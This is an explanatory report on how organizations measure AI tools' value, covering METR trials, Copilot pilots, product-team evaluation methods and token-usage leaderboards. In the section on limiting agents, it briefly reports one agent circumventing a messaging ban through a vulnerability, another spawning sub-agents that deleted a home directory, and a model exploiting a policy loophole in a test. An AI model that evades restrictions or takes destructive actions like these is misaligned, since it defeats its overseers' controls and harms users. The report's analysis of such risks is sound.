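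METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced task times by 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in task time were −38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent, so both include zero. Some people online presented the first estimate as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost, which prompted Bowley's post.

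METR considered its own data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse.

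These gaps in the data probably hide some of AI's benefit, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected AI to help most. Consistent with this, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speedup of 6 percent over the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound and that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

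Since then METR has tried several ways around the problem. In one, a METR researcher studied records of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code, a coding agent. The researcher estimated that it made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks where they used it (METR, 2026), but calls this a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them all the same task, making a piece of training code run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, but the result measures only one model's advantage over the other, so a company can't use it to decide whether to buy either.

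### When the tool changes the work

Some of METR's developers also said that they now chose tasks that suited AI. How much faster AI makes them therefore depends on which tasks the organization counts.

An analyst who used to spend a 40-hour week writing reports might finish them in 36 hours with an AI tool, then use the other four to build interactive charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She is 1.11 times as fast on her old tasks (40 divided by 36) but twice as fast on her new mix of tasks, because she does 80 hours' worth of manual work in 40. Yet she isn't twice as useful to her employer unless the charts are worth as much as a week of reports, and if they were, she would probably have been making them before she had the tool.

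METR (2026) states this as a general rule, adapted from the economics of price indices: the speedup on old tasks is no greater than the gain in value, which is no greater than the speedup on new tasks. The analyst's true gain is therefore between 1.11 and 2. Under the Department for Business and Trade's stricter correction, the four hours spent on charts would count as a loss and cancel the four hours saved on reports, so the tool would have saved her nothing. That is a sensible way to count hours, but it assumes that the charts are worthless.

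In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked them about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. The sample was far from random, and about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. Even so, a company that asks its staff only how much faster they are should expect a larger number than if it asked about value, which is what it needs to know.

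### From saved minutes to results

Even when an AI tool saves time, it may not improve any result the organization cares about. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade spent the time they saved on strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 percent of users who answered the question said they used the time for other tasks. These activities may have been worthwhile, but neither department measured their effects.

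The Department for Business and Trade reports no robust evidence that time savings in its Copilot pilot improved productivity. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement either, although the department consulted only six of them. The department adds that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on them, so the pilot doesn't show that Copilot fails to raise productivity.

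Software companies keep better records, so researchers can follow the time further. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where engineers check one another's changes. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. A survey of only the programmers would have shown the faster coding but not the delays it caused in review.

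### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an organization does everything right: it picks users at random, times the work automatically and checks the quality. It may still be unable to see the effect, because some cases take five minutes and others take two hours whether or not anyone uses AI. A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies from case to case, and δ is the smallest difference the organization wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Analysts usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of seeing one that exists. To meet both conventions, a comparison needs a δ about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of its random error. The square of the standard error is 2σ²/n, so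 n is 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

If tasks take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, an organization needs 16 × 900 / 2.25, or 6,400, cases in each group to reliably detect a 5 percent change (1.5 minutes). With 200 in each group, the smallest change it can reliably detect is about 8.5 minutes, or 28 percent. A tool that cut task times by 15 percent would be worth buying at many prices, but a trial of that size would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the organization might well conclude that the tool doesn't work.

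The number of cases needed is often higher in practice. If only 64 percent of licence holders use the tool in a given week, as in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, the average effect across all licence holders shrinks proportionally, and the study needs almost two and a half times as many cases. Cases from the same person also resemble one another, so 6,400 tasks by 20 employees provide less information than 6,400 tasks by 6,400 employees.

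With a baseline of how long each person took before the launch, analysts can remove much of the variation that has nothing to do with the tool, so they need fewer cases. If the earlier times have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, analysts need about half as many.

### Which gaps are excusable

A firm with ten employees can't be expected to know whether its writing assistant saves them 5 percent of their time, because it will never have enough cases. It also can't be expected to trace a few saved minutes a day to its annual profit. Larger organizations have a fair excuse for not measuring too when their staff refuse to work without AI or when the tool has changed the work they do. METR, which specializes in measurement and paid its participants, still couldn't get a reliable estimate from its second trial.

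The missing baselines are harder to excuse. The Department for Work and Pensions worked out how Copilot was supposed to help its staff in summer 2024, months before the trial began, so it could have sent out its survey then and again the following spring.

Organizations that give scarce licences to whoever asks first also miss a chance to measure the tool's effect, since a lottery would cost about the same. The Department for Business and Trade came close to running a proper experiment. It chose roughly 300 people at random to receive Copilot, and could have compared them with another 300 chosen at random to go without. By the rule of thumb, that comparison could have detected only a fairly large effect, but it would have avoided the bias that comes with volunteers.

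The sample-size problem is also much smaller for systems that deal with the public. A retailer whose refund assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day could withhold it from half its customers and reach 6,400 conversations in each group within a week.

Having too few cases to detect a small change in speed is no excuse for not checking whether a tool's output is right, because estimating an error rate takes far fewer. If a reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen outputs and finds eight with errors, the true rate is probably between 2 and 8 percent. A sample that small would miss rare failures, but it would show whether the tool was wrong about one time in 25 or one time in five, and one employee could do the check in a few days.

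## How product teams test AI features before and after release

An organization can check a sample of outputs to learn how often its tool is wrong, but only once people are using it. The team that builds an AI feature has to decide whether to release it before then, and again whenever someone changes it. Teams mostly choose from six methods: trying the feature out informally, asking experts to review it, running a fixed set of test cases, having a language model grade the outputs, comparing versions on live users, and releasing the feature in stages.

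### From trying it out to a fixed test set

Many teams begin by typing in prompts and reading the replies, which developers call a vibe check. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 12 described starting this way. One, who was building a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person speaking, and entered her marks in a large spreadsheet.

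A developer who spends an afternoon pretending to be a difficult customer will find out whether a refund assistant is rude, confused or easily persuaded. But because she tries perhaps 30 conversations and chooses them all herself, she can't tell how often it makes mistakes. Unless she saves those conversations, she also can't repeat them next month to see whether a new version is better.

In expert review, someone who knows the subject checks the outputs, such as a lawyer checking a legal research tool's answers. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees used this method. An expert can catch fluent but wrong answers and explain the errors. But experts are expensive, and a team can't ask a lawyer to reread 500 answers every time someone edits the prompt (the standing instructions the team gives the model).

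A fixed test set lets the team record those judgments once and reuse them. Each case has an input and a rule for what counts as a pass. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures. Two experts judging a case independently should reach the same verdict. The set should also include cases where the assistant should not act, since a team that tests only valid refund requests may end up with an assistant that approves every request.

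One example in the guide happens to be a refund for a frustrated customer. It combines four kinds of check:

- The records show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed.
- The assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, and sent a confirmation.
- The conversation took no more than ten turns.
- A second language model judged that the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy.

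Ordinary code can run every check except the last, quickly and with the same result each time. Teams check the records because an agent's "words and its actions are separate outputs," as engineers at Salesforce put it.

A fixed set of test cases can catch only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of or already seen. People can also disagree about what should count as a pass. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one. An airline that had deployed the model might reasonably have considered that solution a failure.

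### Language models as judges

Code can't grade empathy or clarity, so teams often give the conversation and a set of written criteria to another language model and ask it for a score. They can do this thousands of times. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, found that about half of the developers surveyed had used a model as a judge. Only 3 percent had tried it and found it useless, but 66 percent agreed that such evaluations were unreliable and often took several attempts to interpret.

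Some of that unreliability is inconsistency, which a team can reduce by running the judge several times and averaging the scores, but this doesn't remove bias. Nahar and colleagues cite research showing that a model may score an answer highly because it is the kind the model itself would have produced.

To find out how good a judge is, a team has to compare its verdicts with those of people, but the overall agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose experts read 200 refund conversations and find 20 bad ones. The judge flags 12 of those 20, along with 18 of the 180 good ones. It agrees with the experts on 174 conversations, or 87 percent, but misses 40 percent of the bad ones. A judge that passed every conversation would agree with the experts on 90 percent.

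*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that every team in its case studies that used a model as a judge also had people review the judge's work. Some teams sent experts the answers the judge rated with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it rated with high confidence. The random sample lets experts find mistakes in high-confidence ratings that would otherwise go unreviewed.

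### Testing on live users

An A/B test randomly splits live users into two groups, gives each group a different version of a feature, and compares the results. In the Microsoft survey, 37 percent of respondents had used A/B tests for changes to an AI feature, and none of them had found the tests useless. One team split its users evenly between an old model and a new one.

A test that compares two versions of an AI feature shows which version does better, but only a holdout group without the feature would show whether either is better than no AI. The result also depends on the metric. If more customer service conversations end without a call to a human, the new version may be solving more problems, or more customers may be giving up.

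In a staged release, the team gives the feature to a few people first, often coworkers, and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. Every Microsoft team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed did this. Some features also went to selected customers who had agreed to try early versions and report problems. One engineer recalled that an early internal release "was not good", and the team learned this before the public saw the feature.

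Staged release limits the damage from a bad feature, but someone still has to notice that it is bad. The Microsoft teams struggled to do this because their telemetry, the data that software automatically collects about its own use, was designed for conventional programs. It clearly recorded crashes but could miss false answers. Few users clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and privacy rules kept developers from reading customers' conversations. Almost all the teams therefore relied on whether users had seen a feature, tried it and kept what it produced. These measures are more informative than click counts, but people also keep wrong answers that look right.

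### How common each method is

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and carried out 20 case studies through interviews. Of the people surveyed, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot. The paper says that 74 percent of these systems "depend primarily on human evaluation". But only 31 respondents answered that question, and they could choose several methods, so the result shows that about 23 of them used human review, not that it was their main method. About half of the 31 used a model as a judge.

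In 15 of the 20 case studies (75 percent), teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, so it would be wrong to count them as teams that don't measure.

In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39 percent of respondents had compared their agent with the alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work. Another 26 percent said that no meaningful baseline existed, which appears to leave about a third who could have made a comparison but didn't. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events for agent builders, and they advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

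Smaller companies seem to do less testing. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, surveyed startups affiliated with an accelerator, a program that supports young companies. Of the 50 they invited, 27 responded between December 2025 and January 2026. Each chose one level on a scale of how developed its testing was:

| Level of testing | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 7 | 25.9% |
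| A few model answers, checked by hand | 9 | 33.3% |
| Structured test sets with automated grading | 3 | 11.1% |
| A/B tests that feed back into development | 6 | 22.2% |

The published figures don't account for the other two companies. At least 11 percent have automated tests, and the share could be as high as a third because the six companies at the highest level may have them too.

At 19 of the 27 companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and three companies relied entirely on users to report problems. Nineteen had little or no confidence after an update that the new version was better. This is a small group of similar companies, and Lu and colleagues were promoting their own method for building tests. Still, a company that has criteria has little reason to tell researchers that it doesn't.

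The Microsoft study covers a company with far more resources, but it dates from 2024 and few people responded. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, a rate below 3 percent, and only 182 of those responses concerned language-model features. Van der Maden and colleagues also report two of the study's figures differently from the original. They write that Microsoft's teams spent 76.6 percent of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3 percent of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products. In the original, 76.6 percent is the share of respondents who reported manual effort, and 36.3 percent appears beside the complaint that many teams lack proper evaluation.

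More resources don't necessarily solve the problem. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, 15 of them at large technology companies, for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Eighteen said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, so quality is hard to judge even in software, which ought to be one of the easier cases because a team can run tests. The interviewees still took testing seriously. One said that without evaluation "you are completely blind," and many now defined their tests early and used them to guide development.

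### Results that nobody can act on

Even teams that get a result may not know what to do with it. Of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 described collecting evaluation data but being unable to turn it into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

Suppose a refund assistant gets 12 percent of the cases in a test set wrong. The prompt may lack instructions for handling gifts. The retrieval step, which looks up documents and passes them to the model, may be fetching last year's policy. Or the model may be misreading dates. Each problem needs a different repair, and the team can't tell from the error rate alone which one caused the errors.

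The team can rerun the failed cases with the correct policy pasted in by hand. If the assistant now gets them right, the retrieval step was probably at fault. Because the model's output varies, the team has to run each case several times. The parts can also interact, and one interviewee described failures that came from a "combination of these six things." Testing every combination of six parts with two settings each would take 64 versions of the system. With 50 cases and three attempts at each, that is 9,600 runs. Changing one part at a time, as van der Maden and colleagues recommend, takes seven versions, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two parts change together.

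Feedback from people can be just as hard to use. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot told the team she found it patronizing. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the whole course of the conversation.

This weakens the motive to measure, because testing takes a team's time whether or not it can use the result. If a team spends a month establishing the 12 percent error rate and can't reduce it, the feature is no better than before, and everyone now knows about a fault the team can't fix. When the next deadline is tight, testing is easy to cut. That last step is an inference, since the interviews didn't cover whether frustrated teams later tested less. But one participant did say it was "very, very difficult" to evaluate in a way that gave valuable results.

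But a team can act on a failure without knowing its cause. The retailer could delay the launch, limit the assistant to simple cases or send more customers to its staff. Some of the teams hadn't agreed to take any steps like these. One interviewee asked what would happen if the score for groundedness, which measures whether answers are based on the supplied documents, was 0.5. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends," and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product. The team hadn't decided which results would stop a release, so better diagnosis wouldn't have helped.

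### From a test result to a decision

The position paper by Palia and colleagues is about this step. They use "illusion of evaluation" for the false assurance that arises when people treat a test result as sufficient evidence for a claim that goes beyond what the test measured. They describe six challenges, which the refund assistant can illustrate:

| Challenge | How it could arise with the refund assistant |
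|---|---|
| Identifying the product's own risks | The team checks for offensive language but not for refunds to the wrong account |
| Making the test realistic | The simulated payment tool accepts every request, but the real one rejects some |
| Interpreting the numbers | Testers trick the assistant in 30 of 100 attempts, which doesn't mean that 30 percent of customers will |
| Verifying the outcome | The assistant says it issued a refund, but the ledger shows no payment |
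| Transferring evidence | The provider tested the model without a payment tool |
| Deciding how much evidence is enough | One payment to a stranger justifies a repair, but 50 faultless conversations don't justify removing the payout limit |

A model's test results in one product may not hold in another. Lu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two commercial agent products on tasks taken from companies' real work. It scored about 64 out of 100 in one and 53 in the other.

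Palia and colleagues propose a written record that connects one version of a product, one claim about it and one decision. The team starts with the decision. Suppose the retailer wants to raise the limit on automatic refunds from $50 to $200. That decision depends on the claim that the assistant follows the policy on refunds of up to $200. The retailer has checked the ledger for 300 test conversations, but all of them were about orders under $50. This evidence only partially supports the claim, because it doesn't show what the assistant does with larger refunds or with customers who have more to gain by cheating. In the record, the team might therefore recommend keeping the $50 limit until it has tested larger orders. It would also name the person who accepts any remaining uncertainty and list the changes, such as a new model, that would require another review.

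A record like this could help teams that have a score but no plan, because they have to state in advance how they will use the result. It wouldn't help them find the cause of a failure. The full template has 13 categories, which is a lot for a startup whose developers test in their spare moments. Palia and colleagues say the level of detail should depend on what is at stake, however. They also warn that the record could become "compliance theater" if organizations reward people for filling it in. No one knows yet whether it improves decisions, and the researchers say it should remain a proposal until studies have tested it.

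### When informal testing is enough

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal "vibe checks" may be a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a sign of poor practice. When many answers are acceptable and users disagree about which is best, an experienced person may notice things that no metric captures. One interviewee called the checks "irreplaceable."

This argument is reasonable for a creative-writing assistant but weaker for a refund assistant, whose decisions are usually right or wrong under a written policy. The interviews show that practitioners find informal checks useful, but not how many failures those checks catch or miss. Some teams also rely on judgment where they don't need to. Nahar and colleagues found Microsoft teams using language models to judge whether generated code had valid syntax, which ordinary software can determine exactly.

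Informal testing also works less well over time. Anthropic's engineers say that teams can get surprisingly far on intuition and manual testing at first. Problems start after launch, when users complain that the agent has got worse and the team can't check. Builders told Lyu and colleagues that a provider's update to the underlying model could change their agent's behaviour even when their own code and prompts stayed the same. A developer who was happy with the refund assistant in March can't tell from memory whether it has changed by June, but she could rerun 50 saved test cases in an afternoon.

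### Limiting what the team can't test

Teams are better protected when they restrict what an agent can do. If an agent can't delete records, its team doesn't need to know how often it would delete the wrong ones. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a workflow that people had largely laid out in advance. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a computer system and proposes repairs for engineers to carry out.

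Limits have to match the possible harm. Capping each refund at $50 reduces the cost of a single mistake, but an assistant that handles 2,000 conversations a day could still pay out $100,000 in wrongful refunds before anyone noticed, so the retailer would need a daily cap too. Neither cap would protect customers whose valid claims the assistant refuses.

The defence is harder to sustain as agents do more on their own. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, an agent will complete ten steps without an error about 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 percent of the time. Agents can correct some of their own mistakes, so the real decline may be less steep, but a team has to test whole tasks to find out. Requiring a person to approve every few steps would restore the limit only if that person checks carefully, and it would use up some of the time the agent was meant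 to save.

Participants told Lyu and colleagues that teams sometimes avoided restrictions that might reduce performance, even when they recognized the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one said. Another described an agent in a live product that spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around a ban on broadcasting messages. In a third account, an agent launched several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. These are individual recollections, so they don't show how common such incidents are.

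Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing important limits outside the prompt, for example by withholding permissions or having separate software intercept the agent's requests. About 81 percent of the builders in their follow-up survey rated this effective.

Even then, the limits may have gaps. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, the model could influence commands that change the computer it runs on. Of those, 137 had some form of approval or authorization, and 103 had a way of isolating the agent from the rest of the system. But projects often gave an agent several ways to perform the same action without applying the same controls to each, and few tests covered deliberate attacks or failures that develop over several steps. Dai and colleagues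 recorded which controls were present, not whether they worked, and companies' private systems may be better or worse.

A retailer might cap refunds at $50 but forget that the assistant can also issue store credit. Testing for this gap is much easier than predicting everything the assistant might do. A tester can attempt a $51 payment by every available route and check whether the payment system rejects it, regardless of the model's reply. The team has to repeat the test whenever it gives the assistant a new tool.

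## Usage targets and orders to add AI to products

A test is useful only if its result can change a decision, and sometimes a company's leaders have already decided that all employees must use AI or that every product team must add it. A team under such an order can still measure whether its tool works, but a bad result won't cancel the order. To check that people complied, the leaders need to know only how much employees use AI or whether the feature has shipped.

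### From an instruction to padding

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, published a memo he had sent to staff. He made "reflexive" use of AI a baseline expectation for all employees. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work, and Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews.

An instruction like this is hard to enforce because a manager can't easily see whether someone has used AI well. Token counts are much easier to get, and Shopify used them to build a leaderboard in 2025. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that it is the earliest he knows of. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told him that the company celebrated its heaviest users, but that he also wanted to see what they were spending the money on.

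A manager can use token counts to decide whom to talk to, but the count becomes a target once staff believe that a low number will be held against them. At Salesforce, according to an engineer who spoke to Gergely, a desktop widget showed developers their own spending on AI coding tools next to a minimum expected amount, recently $100 for one tool and $70 for another. A second tool showed what every colleague had spent. Many developers looked up their colleagues' figures and aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even if nobody has found more work for the AI to do.

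The last step is padding token counts, which engineers call "tokenmaxxing". A fairly new software engineer at Microsoft, worried about job security, told Gergely how they did it. The engineer asked an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, which was about ten times slower than looking them up. They also had it prototype features that nobody planned to release, and gave it jobs that would have been much faster by hand. All of this raised their token count and made them less productive.

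### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

One employee created Meta's leaderboard and named it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days the company used about 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million per employee. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that the top user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average, and that some employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals.

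Gergely calculates that 60 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that Meta paid $100 million or more after discounts. Engineers there told him that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and one blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code. By contrast, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Both accounts could be true of different people, but neither included a measured result, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many of the 60 trillion tokens were padding.

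Meta's head of personnel told employees in 2025 that performance reviews would treat "AI-driven impact" as a "core expectation" for 2026. But employees who have no measure of impact may reasonably expect a manager to look at how many AI tokens they used instead.

The leaderboard closed in April 2026, just after the technology publication The Information reported on it. According to a notice on the page, it closed because employees had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee who built it had taken it down without the company asking. Gergely suspects that Meta had noticed the waste, but neither explanation mentions it. Meta reportedly kept a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use, so the closure doesn't show that the company gave up on counting tokens.

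One long-serving engineer offered Gergely another theory, that Meta's real goal was more usage because records of people working with AI could help train its own coding models. If so, the token count measured something Meta wanted, although records of pointless tasks are presumably poor training data.

Amazon had a formal target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. It also had a leaderboard, KiroRank, which scored employees on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Some employees ran agents on trivial tasks to raise their rank.

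Others padded their usage numbers with MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform that can start code deployments, sort email and interact with the messaging service Slack, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. This could do harm as well as waste money, because an agent with those permissions can make important changes, and someone who launched it only to raise their numbers has little reason to check what it did.

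Amazon said that usage statistics would not affect performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers were watching the numbers, and one described "so much pressure to use these tools". Another, quoted by Mediaweek, cheated after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. This single anonymous account doesn't prove that Amazon's statement was false, since one manager may have ignored the policy. But people respond to the incentives they think they face, so the policy won't stop employees from padding their usage if they don't believe it.

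Amazon closed KiroRank on May 29, 2026. According to 404 Media, the company announced that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff that KiroRank was built with good intentions but had created extra costs, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was only a beta version used by some employees, and that the company discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity.

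The official explanation and the employees' suspicions are compatible. If the goal was more usage, padding helped to achieve it.

Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful. This should be harder to inflate than a token count if someone competent decides what is useful. But it still doesn't measure business outcomes, because useful code can ship without giving customers anything they wanted.

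Shopify kept its count but renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing. Thawar still talks to the heaviest spenders about what they are doing. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the system cuts off their access until they confirm it was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure, so a usage metric can be good for detecting faults. Gergely thinks Thawar would probably have discovered any padding through his conversations. He might have found it among the heaviest spenders, but he wouldn't catch someone who pads just enough to look average, as developers did at Salesforce.

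A drop in usage can also be informative. 404 Media reports that use of Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI agent product, fell by as much as 65 percent across many of the company's teams. People who stop using a tool despite pressure to use AI may well have found a better one, though usage counts alone can't show why they stopped.

### Why a bonus for usage buys padding

Roytburg connects these episodes with Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a more precise version in a 1991 paper on multitask principal–agent problems. An employer wants several things from an employee but can measure only some of them, and the employee has limited time. The more the employer pays for what it can measure, the less time the employee spends on everything else.

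Suppose an employee can spend an hour with an AI tool in one of two ways:

| Activity | Usage per hour | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 10 units | 0 units |
| Finding a good use | 2 units | 5 units |

The employer sees only usage and pays a bonus of $1 a unit. An employee earns $10 an hour by padding usage and $2 an hour by finding a good use for the AI. Tripling the bonus makes the problem worse, because it raises the advantage of padding from $8 an hour to $24.

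On a flat salary, the same employee might spend two hours a week looking for good uses out of curiosity or professional pride, which produces 4 units of usage and 10 of value. With the bonus, the employee spends five hours a week padding usage, which produces 50 units of usage and no value. The dashboard shows that use of AI has risen more than twelvefold.

A minimum target has a similar effect on people who don't care about bonuses. If everyone must reach 20 units a week, an employee can get there with two hours of padding or ten hours of finding good uses. Even a conscientious employee with a deadline might choose padding to get back to work sooner.

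If the employer can measure value, it can pay for that as well. Call the bonus per unit of usage *u* and the bonus per unit of value *v*. Padding earns 10*u* an hour and finding a good use earns 2*u* + 5*v*, so the employee will look for good uses only if

2*u* + 5*v* > 10*u*, or *v* > 1.6*u*

If the employer pays $1 for each unit of usage, it has to pay more than $1.60 for each unit of value to remove the incentive to pad usage. With no usage bonus, any payment for value is enough. In this example, an employer that can measure value therefore has no reason to reward usage.

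An employer often can't measure the value of AI, for the same reasons that Copilot's effect on the British civil service was so hard to establish. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an employer can't measure one of a worker's tasks, a fixed salary may be the best option, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. In their example, paying teachers for test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

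The employer can also make padding harder. At Meta, colleagues could look at the prompts behind a person's token count. If an inspector cancels the credit for the padded usage they find, they have to catch more than 80 percent of it before an hour of padding earns less than 2 units on average and finding a good use is more rewarding. A penalty for getting caught would lower that threshold, as would embarrassment, which Thawar's conversations probably add.

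### How many employers put AI use in appraisals

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the companies that judge employees by how much they use AI. Moody (2026) writes in *Should AI use be tracked in performance reviews?* that almost every Fortune 500 company now tracks its overall use of AI, but a company can do that to manage its bills without judging any individual by it. Thinkers360, a business website, cites a LinkedIn survey from July 2025 in which more than a third of executives planned to include AI skills in performance reviews and hiring decisions within a year. That figure is second-hand, and it describes plans that the companies may not have carried out. It also concerns skill, which an employer could assess without measuring how much anyone uses AI.

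The wording of an appraisal matters more than whether it mentions AI. *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*, from the consultancy Korn Ferry, describes a manager who found a new category called "technology utilization" in her review, next to quality of work. Bryan Ackermann, who leads AI strategy at the firm, sees "an over-rotation" towards usage and doubts that it measures how well people learn. By contrast, VKTR, a publication about AI at work, reports on an e-commerce company that bases about 20 percent of an employee's performance rating on how effectively their supervisor thinks they use AI. Some supervisors will mistake visible activity for results, but fooling one takes more effort than inflating usage figures by running an agent overnight.

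VKTR's other example is a media company that judges employees on whether an AI project's direction was reasonable and whether they tested their assumptions. It doesn't penalize them if the project fails. Employees there have a reason to find out whether a tool works, and can report that it doesn't.

### Copilot buttons in Windows 11

Leaders can give product teams the same kind of order. In *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break*, Helm (2026) argues that every product group at Microsoft has had to devote money, engineers' time and screen space to AI features to support the company's strategy, partly for the benefit of investors. He calls this an "AI tax". Helm is an analyst who has followed Microsoft for more than 25 years, but he writes from outside the company and doesn't quote an order.

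Microsoft introduced its AI assistant, Copilot, to Windows 11 in 2023. Over the next two years it added Copilot buttons to many of the small programs that come with Windows, including Notepad, the Snipping Tool and Photos. According to Windows Central's *You won*, Microsoft put the buttons wherever it could, even where they were poorly made or unnecessary. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, posted that Windows would become an "agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks. He received thousands of replies, overwhelmingly negative. Windows Central's unnamed sources said Microsoft then paused adding buttons to these programs and began to review the existing ones.

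Microsoft announced the decision on March 20, 2026, in *Our commitment to Windows quality*, a letter from Davuluri to people who test early versions of Windows. He promised to focus on AI features that are "genuinely useful" and to start "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points" in the Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad.

The changes were smaller than some headlines suggested. Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) says that by May the company had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from the Snipping Tool and Photos. In Notepad, it had replaced the Copilot icon with the label "Writing Tools" but kept the feature. Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report from the end of July, describes this work as part of making AI in Windows "more intentional" and promises that many of the year's improvements will reach more Windows 11 PCs from the autumn.

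None of the three posts includes data on how many people used the buttons or whether the buttons helped them. Microsoft credits users' feedback for the change of direction. Feedback can show that a feature annoys people, but those who volunteer to test Windows or reply to an executive online aren't typical of its more than a billion users, and someone who liked the button in Photos had little reason to write in. The removal therefore doesn't show that the buttons failed to help. Microsoft may have measured their effect, but it hasn't published any results.

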